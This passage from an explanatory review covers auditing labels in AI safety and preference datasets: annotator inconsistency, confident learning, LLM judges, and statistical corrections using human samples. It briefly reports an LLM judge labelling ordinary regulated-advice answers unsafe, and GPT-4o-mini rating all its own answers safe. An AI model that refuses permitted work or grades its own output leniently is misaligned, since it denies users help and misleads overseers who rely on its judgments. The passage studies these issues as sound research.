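The researchers did this sorting themselves and report no measure of agreement between coders. They sorted largely by the type of content and by whether they thought anyone could hold a stable preference about it. This made it almost automatic that all 18 cases with generic content, such as greetings, would be coded as non-attitudes, a result they offer as support for their categories. Someone might have given the greeting 10 points because they were tired of it, or 100 because the previous chatbot had been rude. The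 44 cases were also selected for their large differences, so they don't show how often people gave the same response similar scores.

The PluriHarms analysis of wording covers only seven pairs of prompts, each rated by 90 to 100 people. One researcher judged that three pairs made equivalent requests in different words and that, in each of the other four, one prompt was more harmful than the other. The 35.7% figure includes all seven pairs. The counts in the appendix imply that at least 106 of the 240 "inconsistent" pairs of ratings came from people who gave a clearly higher score to the prompt that the researcher also considered more harmful.

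The three equivalent pairs are more informative. About 29% of the ratings on them differed by more than 15 points, and 16.7% by more than 30. Two of the prompts asked how to push a nuclear reactor to dangerous power levels while bypassing its safety systems, and one annotator rated them 100 and 0. It is hard to see how a difference in values would explain that gap. Another pair is less convincing evidence. One prompt asks how a security researcher would find weaknesses in an app "without exploiting them", and the other asks for "detailed steps". The researcher treated them as equivalent, but elsewhere counted a stated safety purpose as a reason to rate a prompt less harmful. Three pairs are also too few to estimate how often rewording changes people's judgments in general.

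### What the 18.6% figure measures

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm verdict for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts. For each annotator, they divided the variation in ratings within a theme, such as self-harm, by the variation expected in a random set of that person's ratings, then split the annotators at the median ratio. This measure does not use repeated or reworded items.

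An annotator's ratings can vary widely within a theme and still be consistent. For example, an annotator who rates a request for a crisis line at 5 and a request for methods of self-harm at 95 will vary more than one who rates both at 90. The first annotator is paying closer attention, but will look less consistent if consistency is measured by variation within a theme.

The paper tested the effect on verdicts by repeatedly drawing five annotators per prompt and taking a majority, counting scores above 50 as harmful. Draws from the "consistent" half flipped the verdict on 17 prompts compared with draws from all annotators, and draws from the "inconsistent" half flipped 11. The paper doesn't explain how 17 flips become 18.6%, and it has no comparison with a random half of the annotators. The "consistent" half rated prompts 13.2 points more harmful on average, so verdicts on prompts near the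 cutoff were bound to change. The result shows that the choice of annotators affects verdicts, but not that the discarded half had no real preferences.

### Replies to the paper's argument

The paper considers six replies. One is that statisticians can already model unreliable annotators and difficult items. Ghafouri and colleagues answer that one noise term can't distinguish a non-attitude, which should be discarded, from a preference that depends on wording, which may still be informative if the wording stays fixed. A related reply is that inconsistencies average out in large datasets. Ghafouri and colleagues respond that systematic ones don't, and cite the lower harm ratings from less consistent annotators. That evidence is weak for the reasons above. Truly random answers do tend to cancel out, though they waste money and make the signal harder to detect.

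Another objection is that inconsistent labels come from inattention, not from non-attitudes, where annotators have no settled opinion. Supporters of the non-attitude explanation respond that the inconsistencies vary with wording and content, and persist among annotators who pass attention checks. But someone who passes a check can still lapse on the next item, and a lapse while scoring a greeting looks the same as a non-attitude.

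They accept that repeating items costs money, but repeating a small subset may be enough. They also accept that developers may come to rely less on human feedback, although it remains central to safety training. They agree that nobody knows how common these problems are across datasets, or whether filtering annotators would improve a trained model.

Their practical advice doesn't depend on the disputed percentages. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 20 other items between an item and its repeat, and collecting 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 project. But repeats can't reveal an annotator who always reads "helpful" as "informative" when the project meant "kind".

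### Inferring an annotator's rules from their labels

Oesterling and colleagues try to find such private readings without asking anyone to explain themselves. They distinguish three causes of disagreement. Operational failures, in which annotators misunderstand or mishandle the task, call for better training and quality control. Ambiguous policy needs to be made clearer, and differences in values require a decision about whose views should count. They acknowledge that the last two overlap, because clarifying a policy often means choosing between values.

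Their method builds a simple model of each annotator. They first had GPT-4o list the words and phrases relevant to safety in BeaverTails, a dataset of harm judgments, and condensed the lists into 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software marks which concepts appear in each text, about ten on average. A second program looks for the combinations that best predict when a particular annotator says "unsafe". One version produces a list of rules and counts a text as unsafe if it matches any of them. The concepts describe only what is in a text, so two annotators' rules should differ only in how they judge the same content.

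Oesterling and colleagues first tested this on five language models acting as annotators. Any two models disagreed on about 10% to 20% of the responses about drugs, weapons and banned substances in BeaverTails. They suggest that human annotators would disagree more, so that relabeling the dataset could change 3,000 to 6,000 labels, but this extrapolates from models to people.

The simple models reproduced 71% to 83% of the language models' labels on BeaverTails and 74% to 80% on WildGuardMix, so only some of them reached the accuracy of over 80% reported in the paper's abstract. On WildGuardMix, the rule lists caught only 48% to 62% of the responses that the annotator had called unsafe, which is lower than their overall accuracy.

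Two other tests are more encouraging. The researchers told GPT-4o to treat weapons as safe in one run and drugs as safe in another, and the method recovered the difference from the labels alone. They also had GPT-4o edit unsafe texts to remove the concepts that a simple model of an annotator relied on. The annotator and the simple model gave the same label to most of the edited texts, although some edits only added a disclaimer.

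The researchers then compared each person's rules with rules fitted to safety experts' labels in DICES, a dataset in which 123 people each rated 350 conversations. Some people called a conversation unsafe because of what the user had said, although the instructions asked about the chatbot's response. Others objected when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. Oesterling and colleagues class the first pattern as an operational failure and the other two as ambiguous policy.

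Those classifications are plausible, but they don't come from the method. A person who marks a polite reply to a hateful user as unsafe may have misread the task or may think that politeness condones the hatred, and the label would be the same either way. A team could restate the instruction and give the person similar conversations. If the person stopped marking such replies as unsafe, they had probably misread the task.

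Oesterling and colleagues also fitted rules to the majority label within groups defined by age, education, gender and ethnicity. When a user claimed that the Earth was flat and the chatbot gently changed the subject, Millennials were more likely than older people to call the response unsafe. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, raters with college degrees judged the response unsafe, while those with a high school education or less judged it safe. The researchers illustrate each difference with one conversation and do not claim that group membership caused it. They say their method shows what annotators disagree on, but not why.

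### Asking annotators for their reasons

To find out why annotators disagree, researchers can ask them to explain their labels. In *VariErr NLI*, Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024) gave four annotators 500 pairs of sentences and asked whether the second sentence followed from the first, contradicted it or did neither. The annotators could choose more than one label and wrote a one-sentence reason for each. At least a month later, they read everyone's reasons, including their own, with the names removed, and judged whether each reason made sense for its label.

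The study counted a label as an error if, on a later reading, none of the annotators who had given it still accepted their own reason. In one example, the first sentence said that the price of a newspaper insert "might be as low as 5 or 6 cents", and the second said that inserts can cost as much as $5. One of the four annotators had written that the second sentence followed from the first, but all four, including that annotator, later rejected this reason. Two had written that the first sentence gives a minimum price but no maximum, so the second neither follows from it nor conflicts with it, and all four accepted this. The fourth had written that the sentences conflict because 5 or 6 cents is not $5. The study counted this last label as an error because the annotator who gave it later rejected the reason, even though two of the other three accepted it.

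By this standard, 129 of the 878 distinct labels (14.7%) were errors. If a label instead needed a reason that most of the other annotators accepted, 236 (26.9%) would be errors, nearly twice as many. After the errors under the first standard were removed, items still had 1.5 acceptable labels on average, down from 1.76.

The results also show that an unpopular label isn't necessarily wrong. When Weber-Genzel and colleagues ranked the labels by how few annotators had chosen them, 42 of the first 100 were errors. For each of the other 58, at least one annotator who had chosen the label still stood by it.

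People asked to reconsider can cling to a mistake, or give up a sound reading after seeing that everyone else chose differently. The study also had only four annotators, one of them its first author, and it dealt with logic rather than safety. Annotators' explanations can be misleading too. Oesterling and colleagues cite psychological research showing that people often can't report accurately how they reached a decision. Even so, if someone withdraws a reason after rereading the item, that is better evidence of a slip than a vote count.

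Chew, Eckman and colleagues (2026), in *From Ground Truth to Measurement*, used the same data to estimate how much disagreement comes from the items and how much from the people. Their model for whether a judge accepts a label and its reason is

log-odds of acceptance = overall level + author + judge + item + author–judge pair

The last term is positive if a particular judge accepts a particular author's reasons more often than expected from their general habits. If the items account for most of the variation, the annotators are probably trying to reach the same answer and finding some items hard. If authors and author–judge pairs account for most of it, the annotators may be trying to reach different answers.

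The estimated variances were 0.94 for items, 1.16 for judges, 0.23 for author–judge pairs and 0.02 for authors. Chew and colleagues conclude that the data fit individual interpretations better than a single shared truth. But their own test requires the variances for authors and pairs to be much larger than the variance for items, and both are smaller. The judge variance, the largest, mainly reflects that some judges were stricter than others, which isn't the same as holding different values. The estimates involving people are also very rough because there were only four people. As Chew and colleagues note, two annotators may agree unusually often because they share a shortcut or had the same training, so the results are evidence of real variation in interpretation rather than proof.

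### Whose judgment is the label meant to record?

Even complete knowledge of why annotators disagree doesn't settle which labels are errors. That also depends on what the developers wanted from them. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles. Annotators can extend the designers' judgment to cases the designers have no time to decide, they can supply evidence about something, or they can have authority to decide how the system should behave. Coyne divides evidence into evidence about facts and evidence about a community's views. The paper doesn't define a label error, but each role implies a definition:

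| Annotators' role | A label is an error if | Does being outvoted count against it? |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | The designers would have decided differently | Only as a hint that the annotator misread the designers |
| Evidence about facts | It gets the fact wrong | Yes, if the other annotators are competent and independent |
| Evidence about a community's views | The annotator misreports their own view or, if asked about other people, misjudges theirs | No, because the split is what the developers want to measure |
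| Authority | The annotator slipped, misunderstood the question or used the term in an unreasonable sense | It may lose the vote, but that doesn't make it an error |

Coyne places OpenAI's InstructGPT in the first row, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened annotators for agreement with them. An auditor can fairly check such labels against the designers' answers. Coyne treats Anthropic's early work on helpful and harmless assistants as a case of evidence, because the crowd workers decided for themselves what both words meant. A label that differs from an auditor's own definition of harm is therefore not an error in that dataset.

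The right checks also depend on the annotators' role. When a project is recording a community's range of views, it makes little sense to measure agreement between annotators or compare their labels with the designers' reference labels. Showing the same annotator an item twice is still a fair test, because people should usually be able to report the same opinion a week later.

Coyne's authority model requires the annotators to be a random or representative group, like a small legislature, and the company to agree to be bound by their decisions. The crowd workers behind Anthropic's early dataset did not have this authority. If a company overrules its annotators whenever it disagrees but describes its model as reflecting the public's values, it is shifting responsibility for decisions it still controls.

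Coyne recommends choosing the annotators' role for each question instead of once for the whole dataset. Designers can decide on tone, because they have a legitimate interest in how their product talks. Judging whether a medication dose is correct requires evidence about facts, while judging whether something is offensive requires evidence about a community. Coyne prefers to have a representative body decide how a model handles political controversies, even whether it should say who won the 2020 US election. Coyne grants that the election has a factual answer, but argues that the choice to answer or refuse is a matter of democratic legitimacy. A critic could reply that a majority shouldn't be able to stop a model from stating a fact.

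A single safety label often mixes several of these questions. For example, annotators may have to judge both whether two cleaners produce a toxic gas when mixed, which is a question of chemistry, and whether a chatbot should name them, which is a policy decision that the company can make itself or delegate to a representative group. If annotators answer both questions with a single label, nobody can tell which one they disagreed about.

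### How to settle a disputed label

If the written rule decides the case, the number of votes on each side doesn't matter. If the rule is flawed, the team has to revise the codebook before settling the label.

Majority voting suits questions of fact that annotators can answer from the text, if they work independently and are more often right than wrong. It can also be a fair way for a representative group to decide. Coyne notes that people have more reason to accept losing a vote if they have a chance of winning others. A minority that loses on every item has no such chance, so a team should check whether the same annotators are always outvoted.

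Experts should decide questions that require specialist knowledge. If four annotators see nothing wrong with recommending ibuprofen to someone who takes warfarin and a pharmacist objects, the pharmacist's label should be used. The pharmacist's view of an offensive joke or of company policy should count no more than anyone else's.

Discussion works best when someone may have overlooked a detail or read a rule differently. In the usual procedure, as Weber-Genzel and colleagues describe it, annotators talk until they agree, and the labels they abandon count as errors. But people can give way because a colleague is more senior or more stubborn. A safer approach is to collect written reasons first, circulate them without names and have each person decide again alone. The team should accept "we still disagree" as a possible result, because forcing agreement would erase the differences the team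 is trying to identify.

Teams should keep the full distribution of votes when annotators still disagree after getting a clear rule, labeling the item again and exchanging reasons, or when the project set out to measure a community's views. Chew and colleagues suggest training on such distributions instead of a single consensus label. But a few votes give a poor estimate of a community's views. If three of five randomly chosen people call a response harmful, the margin of error on that 60% is about 43 percentage points. With 123 people, as in DICES, it would be about 9 points.

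Keeping the distribution doesn't determine what the model should do. Oesterling and colleagues suggest combining the majority's rules with those unique to underrepresented groups, so that a developer can flag anything one of those groups considers unsafe. This protects people whom a majority would ignore. But the added rules can only cause more responses to be flagged as unsafe, so the views of a group that finds the majority too cautious would have no effect.

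Whatever the method, the record should include:

- each person's original label, reason and any doubt, under a stable anonymous ID
- the date, the exact wording shown and the version of the codebook
- whether the person could see the original label or anyone else's
- any later change of mind, stored beside the first answer instead of replacing it
- who settled the case, by what method and on what grounds
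- the cause of the disagreement, or "unknown" if nobody established it

For the list of cleaners, the entry might record that three people chose "harmful" and two chose "safe", that the rule didn't cover warnings, and that the policy owner ruled the response safe. If the company later changes its policy, the team can find and reconsider every label that depended on that ruling without asking the five annotators to start again.

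## Can language models carry out the audit?

Language models can do much of the work of an audit, but they can't establish an error rate unless people check a random sample of their output. Auditors might use a model to flag labels that look wrong, to code a whole dataset with a codebook, or to find patterns the codebook doesn't cover. A list of flagged labels is useful even if half of them are correct, because a person will look at each one. Mistakes in coding a whole dataset matter more, because the codes go straight into a published percentage. A newly found pattern is only a hypothesis until someone tests it.

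Some labeling problems can be found without a language model. *Feedback Gerrymandering* (2026) examines a released file from BeaverTails, a dataset of harm judgments. The file has 33,396 rows but only 11,088 distinct question–answer pairs, and 3,075 of those pairs (28%) are labeled "safe" in some rows and "unsafe" in others. A short program that compares texts will find every such conflict, but the file doesn't record why the labels differ.

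### Confident learning

Northcutt and colleagues found suspicious labels in their ten test sets with a method called confident learning. It uses an ordinary classifier trained on the same labels that the auditors want to check. For safety labels it would work like this:

1. The auditors split the dataset into parts. They train a classifier on all the parts but one, have it predict the labels in the remaining part, and repeat this until every prompt has a prediction from a classifier that wasn't trained on it.
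2. They set a threshold for each category, equal to the average probability the classifier assigns to that category among the prompts that carry its label. Suppose the thresholds are 0.90 for "harmful" and 0.80 for "safe".
3. They count a prompt as probably harmful if its probability of being harmful is at least 0.90, whatever its label. A prompt labeled safe with a probability of 0.93 counts as probably harmful. One with a probability of 0.70 counts as neither, although the classifier leans toward "harmful".
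4. They scale up the counts. If 600 of 1,000 prompts labeled safe count as probably safe, 20 as probably harmful and 380 as neither, then 20 out of 620, or 3.2%, look wrong. The estimate is 32 wrong labels in the 1,000.
5. They flag about that many prompts for review, starting with those whose labels the classifier finds least probable.

Separate thresholds account for a classifier's tendency to be more confident about one category than another. But the method still assumes that most labels are right and that the wrong ones don't follow a pattern the classifier can learn.

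*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) describes a dataset that violates this assumption. RVL-CDIP contains 400,000 scanned pages from lawsuits against tobacco companies, sorted into 16 categories such as letter, memo and invoice. Seven student volunteers spent about two years checking every page's label against written criteria. The project lead rechecked every label the volunteers rejected or were unsure about, and a sample of those they accepted.

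In the test set of 40,000 pages, the reviewers found that 11.8% of the labels were wrong or couldn't be settled. Larson and Leach then ran confident learning with 11 classifiers, which gave estimated error rates of 2.0% to 6.0%. Between 40% and 57% of the pages it flagged had a bad label, but those pages accounted for only 10% to 23% of all the bad labels.

The most accurate of the 11 classifiers produced the lowest estimate and caught the fewest bad labels because it had learned the dataset's mistakes. In the test set, 31% of the pages labeled "letter" had a bad label, but the method flagged fewer than 6% of them. Most of the letters that the reviewers relabeled were memos, and a classifier trained on thousands of memos labeled "letter" will confidently label other memos the same way.

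The 11.8% depends on criteria that Larson and Leach wrote themselves, because the dataset's creators never published any. The method caught 11% to 26% of the mislabeled pages that belonged in another of the 16 categories. It did little worse on pages that fit none of them, which are about half of the errors in the full dataset, although a method that looks for a better category might be expected to miss those. Mislabeled pages that belonged in another category make up 2.9% of the test set, so an estimate of 2% to 6% could look about right for that kind of error, even though most of the flagged pages were other pages.

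A sample read by people came much closer to the full review's result. The same researchers had earlier checked 1,000 training pages from each category and estimated that 8.1% of the labels were wrong. The full review found 9.0% by the same definition.

Safety labels could easily contain learnable mistakes of this kind. If a vendor's annotators mark every response that mentions a dose as harmful, a classifier trained on their labels will do the same, and confident learning won't flag the mistakes.

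### Language models that look for errors

A language model not trained on a dataset doesn't learn the dataset's mistakes in this way. In *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024) tested such models on four datasets from TRUE, a benchmark for judging whether a text is factually consistent with its source. They randomly sampled 160 items from each dataset, had four language models label them with four prompts each, and averaged the results.

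The models' combined label differed from the original on 182 of the 640 items. Two of the researchers coded those items without seeing either label, then discussed their disagreements. They agreed with the models' label on 84 items and with the original label on the other 98. The resulting error rates ranged from 6.2% in the paraphrase dataset to 21.2% in the dialogue dataset.

When the models contradicted a label, they were wrong slightly more often than right. But when their confidence was above 95%, more than two thirds of the disputed labels were real errors. An auditor could use the confidence scores to decide which items to read first, but shouldn't automatically replace labels whenever the models disagree.

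The error rates are probably too low, because nobody rechecked the 458 items on which the models agreed with the original label. This also makes the models look better in the paper's comparison with human annotators, which counts them as correct on all 458.

In *First-Order In-Context Shapley*, Song, Watson and colleagues (2026) audited the preference pairs in the test split of HH-RLHF using only language models. For each pair, they found the 15 pairs with the most similar prompts. They then measured the probability that a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, assigned to the recorded preference, first without an example and then with one of the similar pairs and its label. A label is suspicious if examples from similar conversations make it much less probable. They also flagged labels whose probability was very low until the model was given an example.

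This flagged 450 of the 8,552 test pairs. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared each flagged pair with the similar pair that had most reduced its probability, and decided whether either label was objectively wrong. It confirmed 191 errors, about 140 in flagged pairs and the rest in the comparison pairs.

One confirmed error is hard to dispute. A user who has had a few drinks asks whether it is all right to drive and then says, "I think I am finez." The response that the dataset marks as preferred suggests trying to drive as a test. The other response advises against driving drunk and offers to call a car.

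Many of the others must be less clear, because two more models that judged the same comparisons often disagreed with Gemini. At least two of the three models agreed on 118 errors, and all three agreed on only 38. Song and colleagues attribute the disagreement mainly to how readily each model called a label wrong. No person checked any of the errors.

Gemini also judged the label wrong in 18.4% of randomly chosen pairs, compared with 31.5% of the flagged ones. If those judgments were right, the test split would contain nearly 1,600 wrong labels, and the flags would have found fewer than a tenth of them. But Gemini may have been too strict, in which case many of the 191 "errors" aren't errors. The study collected no new human labels, so it can't show which is true. Gemini was given the original labels, along with guidelines that put harmlessness ahead of helpfulness. Workers on the helpful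 portion of HH-RLHF had chosen whichever response was more helpful, so a label could follow their instructions and still be wrong under Gemini's guidelines.

The remaining audit, *CourtGuard* (Suleymanov, Bayramov and colleagues, 2026), left the final decision to people. One copy of a language model argued that a response broke a safety policy, and another argued that it complied. A third scored the threat and gave a verdict. All three copies could cite passages retrieved from published policies. When the verdict conflicted with a dataset's label, three human auditors read the system's reasoning, and the researchers reversed the label only if all three auditors agreed with the verdict. They reversed 14.7% of the labels they audited from BeaverTails and 14.4% from ToxicChat, a set of real conversations with a chatbot.

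Unanimity is a demanding standard, but the auditors had just read a prepared argument for changing the label, which is a stronger influence than seeing someone else's answer. The audit also concentrated on responses that the system flagged as violations, so it would have missed most safe responses labeled unsafe. The system applied policies from OpenAI and the industry group MLCommons instead of the rules the original annotators had followed, so some reversals may reflect a change of standard. On BeaverTails, other reversals may only have given a pair the label that another copy of it already had.

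| Audit | How items reached the reviewers | Who confirmed the errors | What the reviewers could see |
|---|---|---|---|
| RVL-CDIP | Every page | Student volunteers and the project lead | The original label |
| TRUE | Random sample, then only items on which the models contradicted the label | Two of the researchers | Neither label |
| HH-RLHF test split | Flagged by a small model, plus a similar pair for each | One to three language models | The original labels |
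| CourtGuard | Mostly responses the system called violations | Three people, unanimously | The system's reasoning |

Only the RVL-CDIP review can give an error rate for its whole dataset. The TRUE study can give a minimum error rate for each of its datasets, if its two experts were right.

### Coding a whole dataset

A model that codes every item needs to be consistent as well as accurate. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) tested six LLM judges on about 350 questions, each with an answer from GPT-4o-mini. Most questions were requests for a decision about someone or for advice in a regulated field such as finance. The rest concerned violence, crime, self-harm and similar subjects. The judges rated each answer on six yes-or-no criteria, such as whether it was safe and whether it contained a warning.

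| Question about the answer (English) | Regulated advice and decisions: alpha | Same code | Violence and similar: alpha | Same code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | −0.04 | 74% | 0.60 | 92% |
| Does it refuse? | 0.40 | 99.8% | 0.90 | 95% |
| Does it include warnings? | 0.13 | 82% | 0.52 | 81% |

On regulated advice, the judges agreed about safety no more often than expected by chance. Most judges called nearly every answer safe, while Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe, giving the reason that a language model shouldn't offer such advice. This looks more like a disagreement about policy than a set of errors. The prompt called for a safety judgment without specifying whether a chatbot may estimate someone's credit score, so each model had to supply its own rule. A codebook entry on this question might remove much of the disagreement.

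Single judges also coded different versions of the same answer inconsistently. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each advice answer in ten ways without changing its facts or overall assessment. Gemini 2.5 Flash's safety codes for these versions had an alpha of only 0.34. Gemini also coded the Hindi translation of one answer as unsafe because it lacked warnings, but coded the English original as safe although it lacked them too. The study has no human codes, so it can't show which judge was right. It also doesn't test the strongest models of late 2026.

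Even a model that is accurate overall can distort a comparison if it makes more errors on one group than on another. Suppose two vendors supply responses, and 5% of each vendor's responses are harmful. A model correctly flags 80% of the harmful ones. It also wrongly flags 2% of the first vendor's harmless responses and 6% of the second's, because the second vendor's writers include more safety warnings. The model would label 5.9% of the first vendor's responses and 9.7% of the second's as harmful. More than 93% of its labels for each vendor would be correct, but the company might drop the second vendor even though its responses are harmful no more often than the first's.

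*Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) measured how often researchers would reach a wrong conclusion if a language model did their coding. The team repeated 37 coding tasks from 21 published social-science studies with 18 language models, then used the codes to test 2,361 hypotheses. About 31% of the conclusions were wrong even with the best models, and about half were wrong with small models, when judged against the conclusions from human labels. Higher accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but didn't remove it, and the risk was greatest when the effect under study was small.

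The study also found that a researcher who wanted a particular result could nearly always get it by trying a few differently worded prompts. The same thing can happen to an honest auditor who keeps adjusting the prompt until the numbers look plausible. Auditors can avoid this by committing to a model and prompt before they see any results. That doesn't make the codes correct, however, and the human labels used as the standard in this study contain errors too.

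### Correcting the model's codes with a human sample

Statistical methods let researchers use cheap, imperfect model codes without biasing their estimates. The model codes every item, people code a random sample, and researchers use the difference between the two in that sample to correct the estimate for the full set. Two well-known versions are design-based supervised learning, introduced in *Using Imperfect Surrogates for Downstream Inference* (Egami, Hinck and colleagues, 2023), and prediction-powered inference, introduced in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023).

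Suppose a model codes the chosen responses in all 20,000 of the team's preference pairs and marks 1,600 (8%) as harmful. Human coders then code a random sample of 400 responses without seeing the model's codes.

| | Coders say harmful | Coders say not harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Model says harmful | 15 | 13 |
| Model says not harmful | 3 | 369 |

In this sample the model marks 28 responses as harmful (7%) and the coders mark 18 (4.5%), so the model's rate is 2.5 points too high. Subtracting 2.5 points from the model's 8% for the whole dataset gives a corrected estimate of 5.5%.

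The coders' figure alone would have been 4.5%. The corrected estimate is higher because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer flagged responses than the dataset as a whole (7% against 8%), which suggests that it also contained slightly fewer harmful ones. How far to trust that suggestion depends on how good the model is. A more general formula includes a weight, w:

estimate = coders' rate in the sample + w × (model's rate in the dataset − model's rate in the sample)

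With w = 0 the team ignores the model, and with w = 1 it gets the estimate above.

| Weight on the model | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.5% | 2.0 points |
| 0.5 | 5.0% | 1.6 points |
| 1 | 5.5% | 2.0 points |

With full weight, the model adds almost nothing to precision because nearly half of its flags are false alarms. With a weight of about a half, which is close to optimal here, the 400 human codes give the same precision as roughly 680 would without the model. Later versions of prediction-powered inference choose the weight from the data. If the model had disagreed with the coders on only four of the 400 responses, the margin of error would have fallen to about one point.

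Design-based supervised learning gets the same 5.5% by giving every response a corrected value. For a response that nobody checked, the value is the model's code, 1 for harmful and 0 for not harmful. For a checked response, it is

model's code + (coder's code − model's code) / chance of selection

Each response had a 2% chance of selection, so the correction is divided by 0.02, which multiplies it by 50. A false alarm gets 1 − 50 = −49, and a harmful response that the model missed gets 0 + 50 = 50. The corrected values make no sense individually, but their average over the 20,000 responses is 5.5%. The team can also use them in place of the codes in a regression, for example to test whether harmful responses are more common in long conversations. In the example with two vendors, the team would see from the human sample that the model raised more false alarms on the second vendor's responses,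 if people coded enough responses from each vendor.

The Rogan–Gladen correction breaks down when the model detects almost nothing. On one source of images, for example, Guo found that the LLM judges flagged only one of the 14 labels that a human annotator called wrong, and reported the corrected estimate as unstable. The methods described here remain unbiased even when the model is useless, although it then gives them no advantage.

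Human checks need a random sample in which every item has a known chance of selection, including items the model didn't flag. The number of checks varies widely between applications. In *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026), a study of how models label toxic comments, it ranges from 250 human labels to more than 8,000, depending on the model and the setting.

### When the human sample is also wrong

These corrections make the estimate match the result the human coders would have reached if they had labeled the whole dataset. If the coders make random mistakes that cancel out, the margin of error grows but the estimate stays centered on the right value. If their mistakes are mostly missed harmful responses, the corrected estimate will be too low, and a larger sample will narrow the margin of error without removing the bias.

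To test the human annotator who served as the reference in the image study, Guo mixed in 30 images whose labels were already known to be right or wrong. The annotator never called a correct label wrong but accepted four of the 14 wrong ones (29%). If the coders of the 400 responses missed harmful ones at that rate, the estimate of 5.0% would correspond to a true rate of about 7%. That adjustment would be very rough, because four misses in 14 are compatible with a miss rate anywhere from 8% to 58%.

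Teams can deal with random differences between coders more easily than with mistakes that all the coders share. *"You" Is Not Toxic* adds a term for variation between raters to its confidence intervals when each human label comes from one of several people who rated the comment. A team running a preference audit could estimate this term by having a second person code part of the sample. To find a shared mistake, the team would need other evidence, such as a pharmacist's opinion on the responses about medicines.

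### Finding categories that nobody specified

A codebook measures only the features that people thought to include in it. Bhattacharjee and colleagues looked for sycophancy because they already suspected it. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that searches preference data for differences between responses without a predefined list of categories.

1. Software converts each response into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its meaning, and subtracts the rejected or second response's numbers from the other's. What remains represents how the two responses differ.
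2. A sparse autoencoder, a neural network that describes complicated data with a small number of features, learns to rebuild these differences from a few features at a time. One feature might have high values whenever the first response refuses and the second doesn't.
3. The numbers don't come with names, so a language model reads pairs with high and low values for a feature and writes a short description, such as "refuses the request".
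4. The researchers check the description on other pairs. If a language model that sees only the description can't tell which response has the feature, they shouldn't rely on it.
5. A regression estimates how much each feature changes the chance that annotators prefer a response, with an adjustment for length.

The features from the third step show which preferences a dataset can measure, since annotators can't express a preference for jokes if neither response ever contains one. The regression in the fifth step shows which differences between the responses were associated with the annotators' choices.

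Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. A small number of interpretable features accounted for most of what an opaque model could predict about annotators' choices. The same feature could have opposite effects in different datasets. Reddit users preferred informal responses and jokes, while annotators in HH-RLHF and PRISM tended to reject them. A developer who combined these datasets would train a model on conflicting preferences about tone.

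The most important finding for safety is that users of LMArena, a later name for Chatbot Arena, tended to vote against refusals, often in favor of toxic content. A developer who trains on those votes could reward a model for answering harmful requests. An audit for label errors could easily have missed this, because the users broke no rule when they voted for the answer they preferred, as the site asked them to.

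A vote against a refusal isn't necessarily a safety problem. Someone who asks how to kill a computer process and gets a lecture about violence has good reason to vote for the other answer. To tell reasonable votes from harmful ones, auditors need a codebook that distinguishes justified refusals from unjustified ones, and coders to apply it to the votes. The codebook could start from Lyu and Rahmani's rules for refusals.

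Like the sycophancy codes, the features show what goes along with a preference, not the reason for it. Searching many features will also produce some false leads. If a team tests, at the usual 5% significance level, 40 features that have no effect, about two will look significant by chance. Auditors should therefore confirm a new category on pairs that weren't used to find it. They should also have people code some of those pairs, because the language model that checks a description may miss the same things as the one that wrote it.

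### Should models replace human coders?

Human coders aren't a very high standard for a model to beat. When Chehbouni and colleagues coded 400 HH-RLHF conversations twice, the two sets matched only about 70% of the time. Models are also faster. The students who reviewed RVL-CDIP needed two years, while Song and colleagues' small model scored all 160,800 training pairs in HH-RLHF in under ten hours of processor time. Gemini judged 8,500 comparisons in 14 minutes. As far as anyone knows, a model can also read disturbing material without being harmed, which Suleymanov and colleagues count among the main benefits of their system.

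Models can be very accurate on factual questions. In *SynthAVE*, a panel of 21 language models checked labels describing products. Of 400 labels that a majority of the panel supported, an expert overturned only 3%. A second expert relabeled the same 400 and agreed with the first on 395. Few human teams do as well, so a company would have a hard time justifying a large team of human coders for questions like these, where the text determines the answer. Many of the discouraging results above come from models much weaker than today's best.

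But these arguments concern accuracy and cost, and an audit also requires the auditor's mistakes to be independent of the original annotator's. Suppose a model labeled 10,000 prompts as harmful or safe and got 8% wrong, and a second model with the same error rate audits the labels. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, the auditor will contradict about 92% of the wrong labels. If half of the mistakes are shared, it will contradict only half of the wrong labels. The models will then disagree on 8% of the prompts instead of about 15%, so the dataset will look cleaner even though it contains just as many errors.

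Language models are likely to share mistakes because developers train many of them on similar text and preference data, and often on one another's outputs. In the study by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini wrote the answers and was also one of the six judges. It rated all 300 of its answers on regulated advice safe, in all six languages. Its reading of "safe" may be reasonable, since most of the other judges were nearly as lenient, but a judge that rates all its own answers safe adds nothing to an audit. Song and colleagues found that three other language models disagreed with the dataset's label on 73% to 83% of the errors that Gemini had confirmed, compared with about 37% of all test pairs. Gemini may have been right, or all four models may have similar preferences, a possibility the researchers acknowledge.

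Hiring people doesn't guarantee independence either. Nahum and colleagues note that crowd workers increasingly use language models for their tasks, so a company that hires people may still receive a model's judgments. Human coders also share mistakes, but their mistakes are less likely to match those of the model that wrote or labeled the data. And when a label is supposed to record what people prefer, a model can only predict that preference.

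The sensible arrangement is for models to code every item and for people to check a random sample. The sample should include items on which every model agrees with the original label, because otherwise nobody would notice a mistake that the models share with the annotator.

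## Does correcting the labels change the trained model?

Correcting labels can change what a model learns, especially when the errors all push it in the same direction. Random errors mostly make the model less confident in what it would have learned without them. It is hard to judge the benefit of correcting labels from published experiments, because many of the researchers who cleaned a dataset also removed difficult pairs or tested the model against the same standard they had used for cleaning.

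### Random errors and one-sided errors

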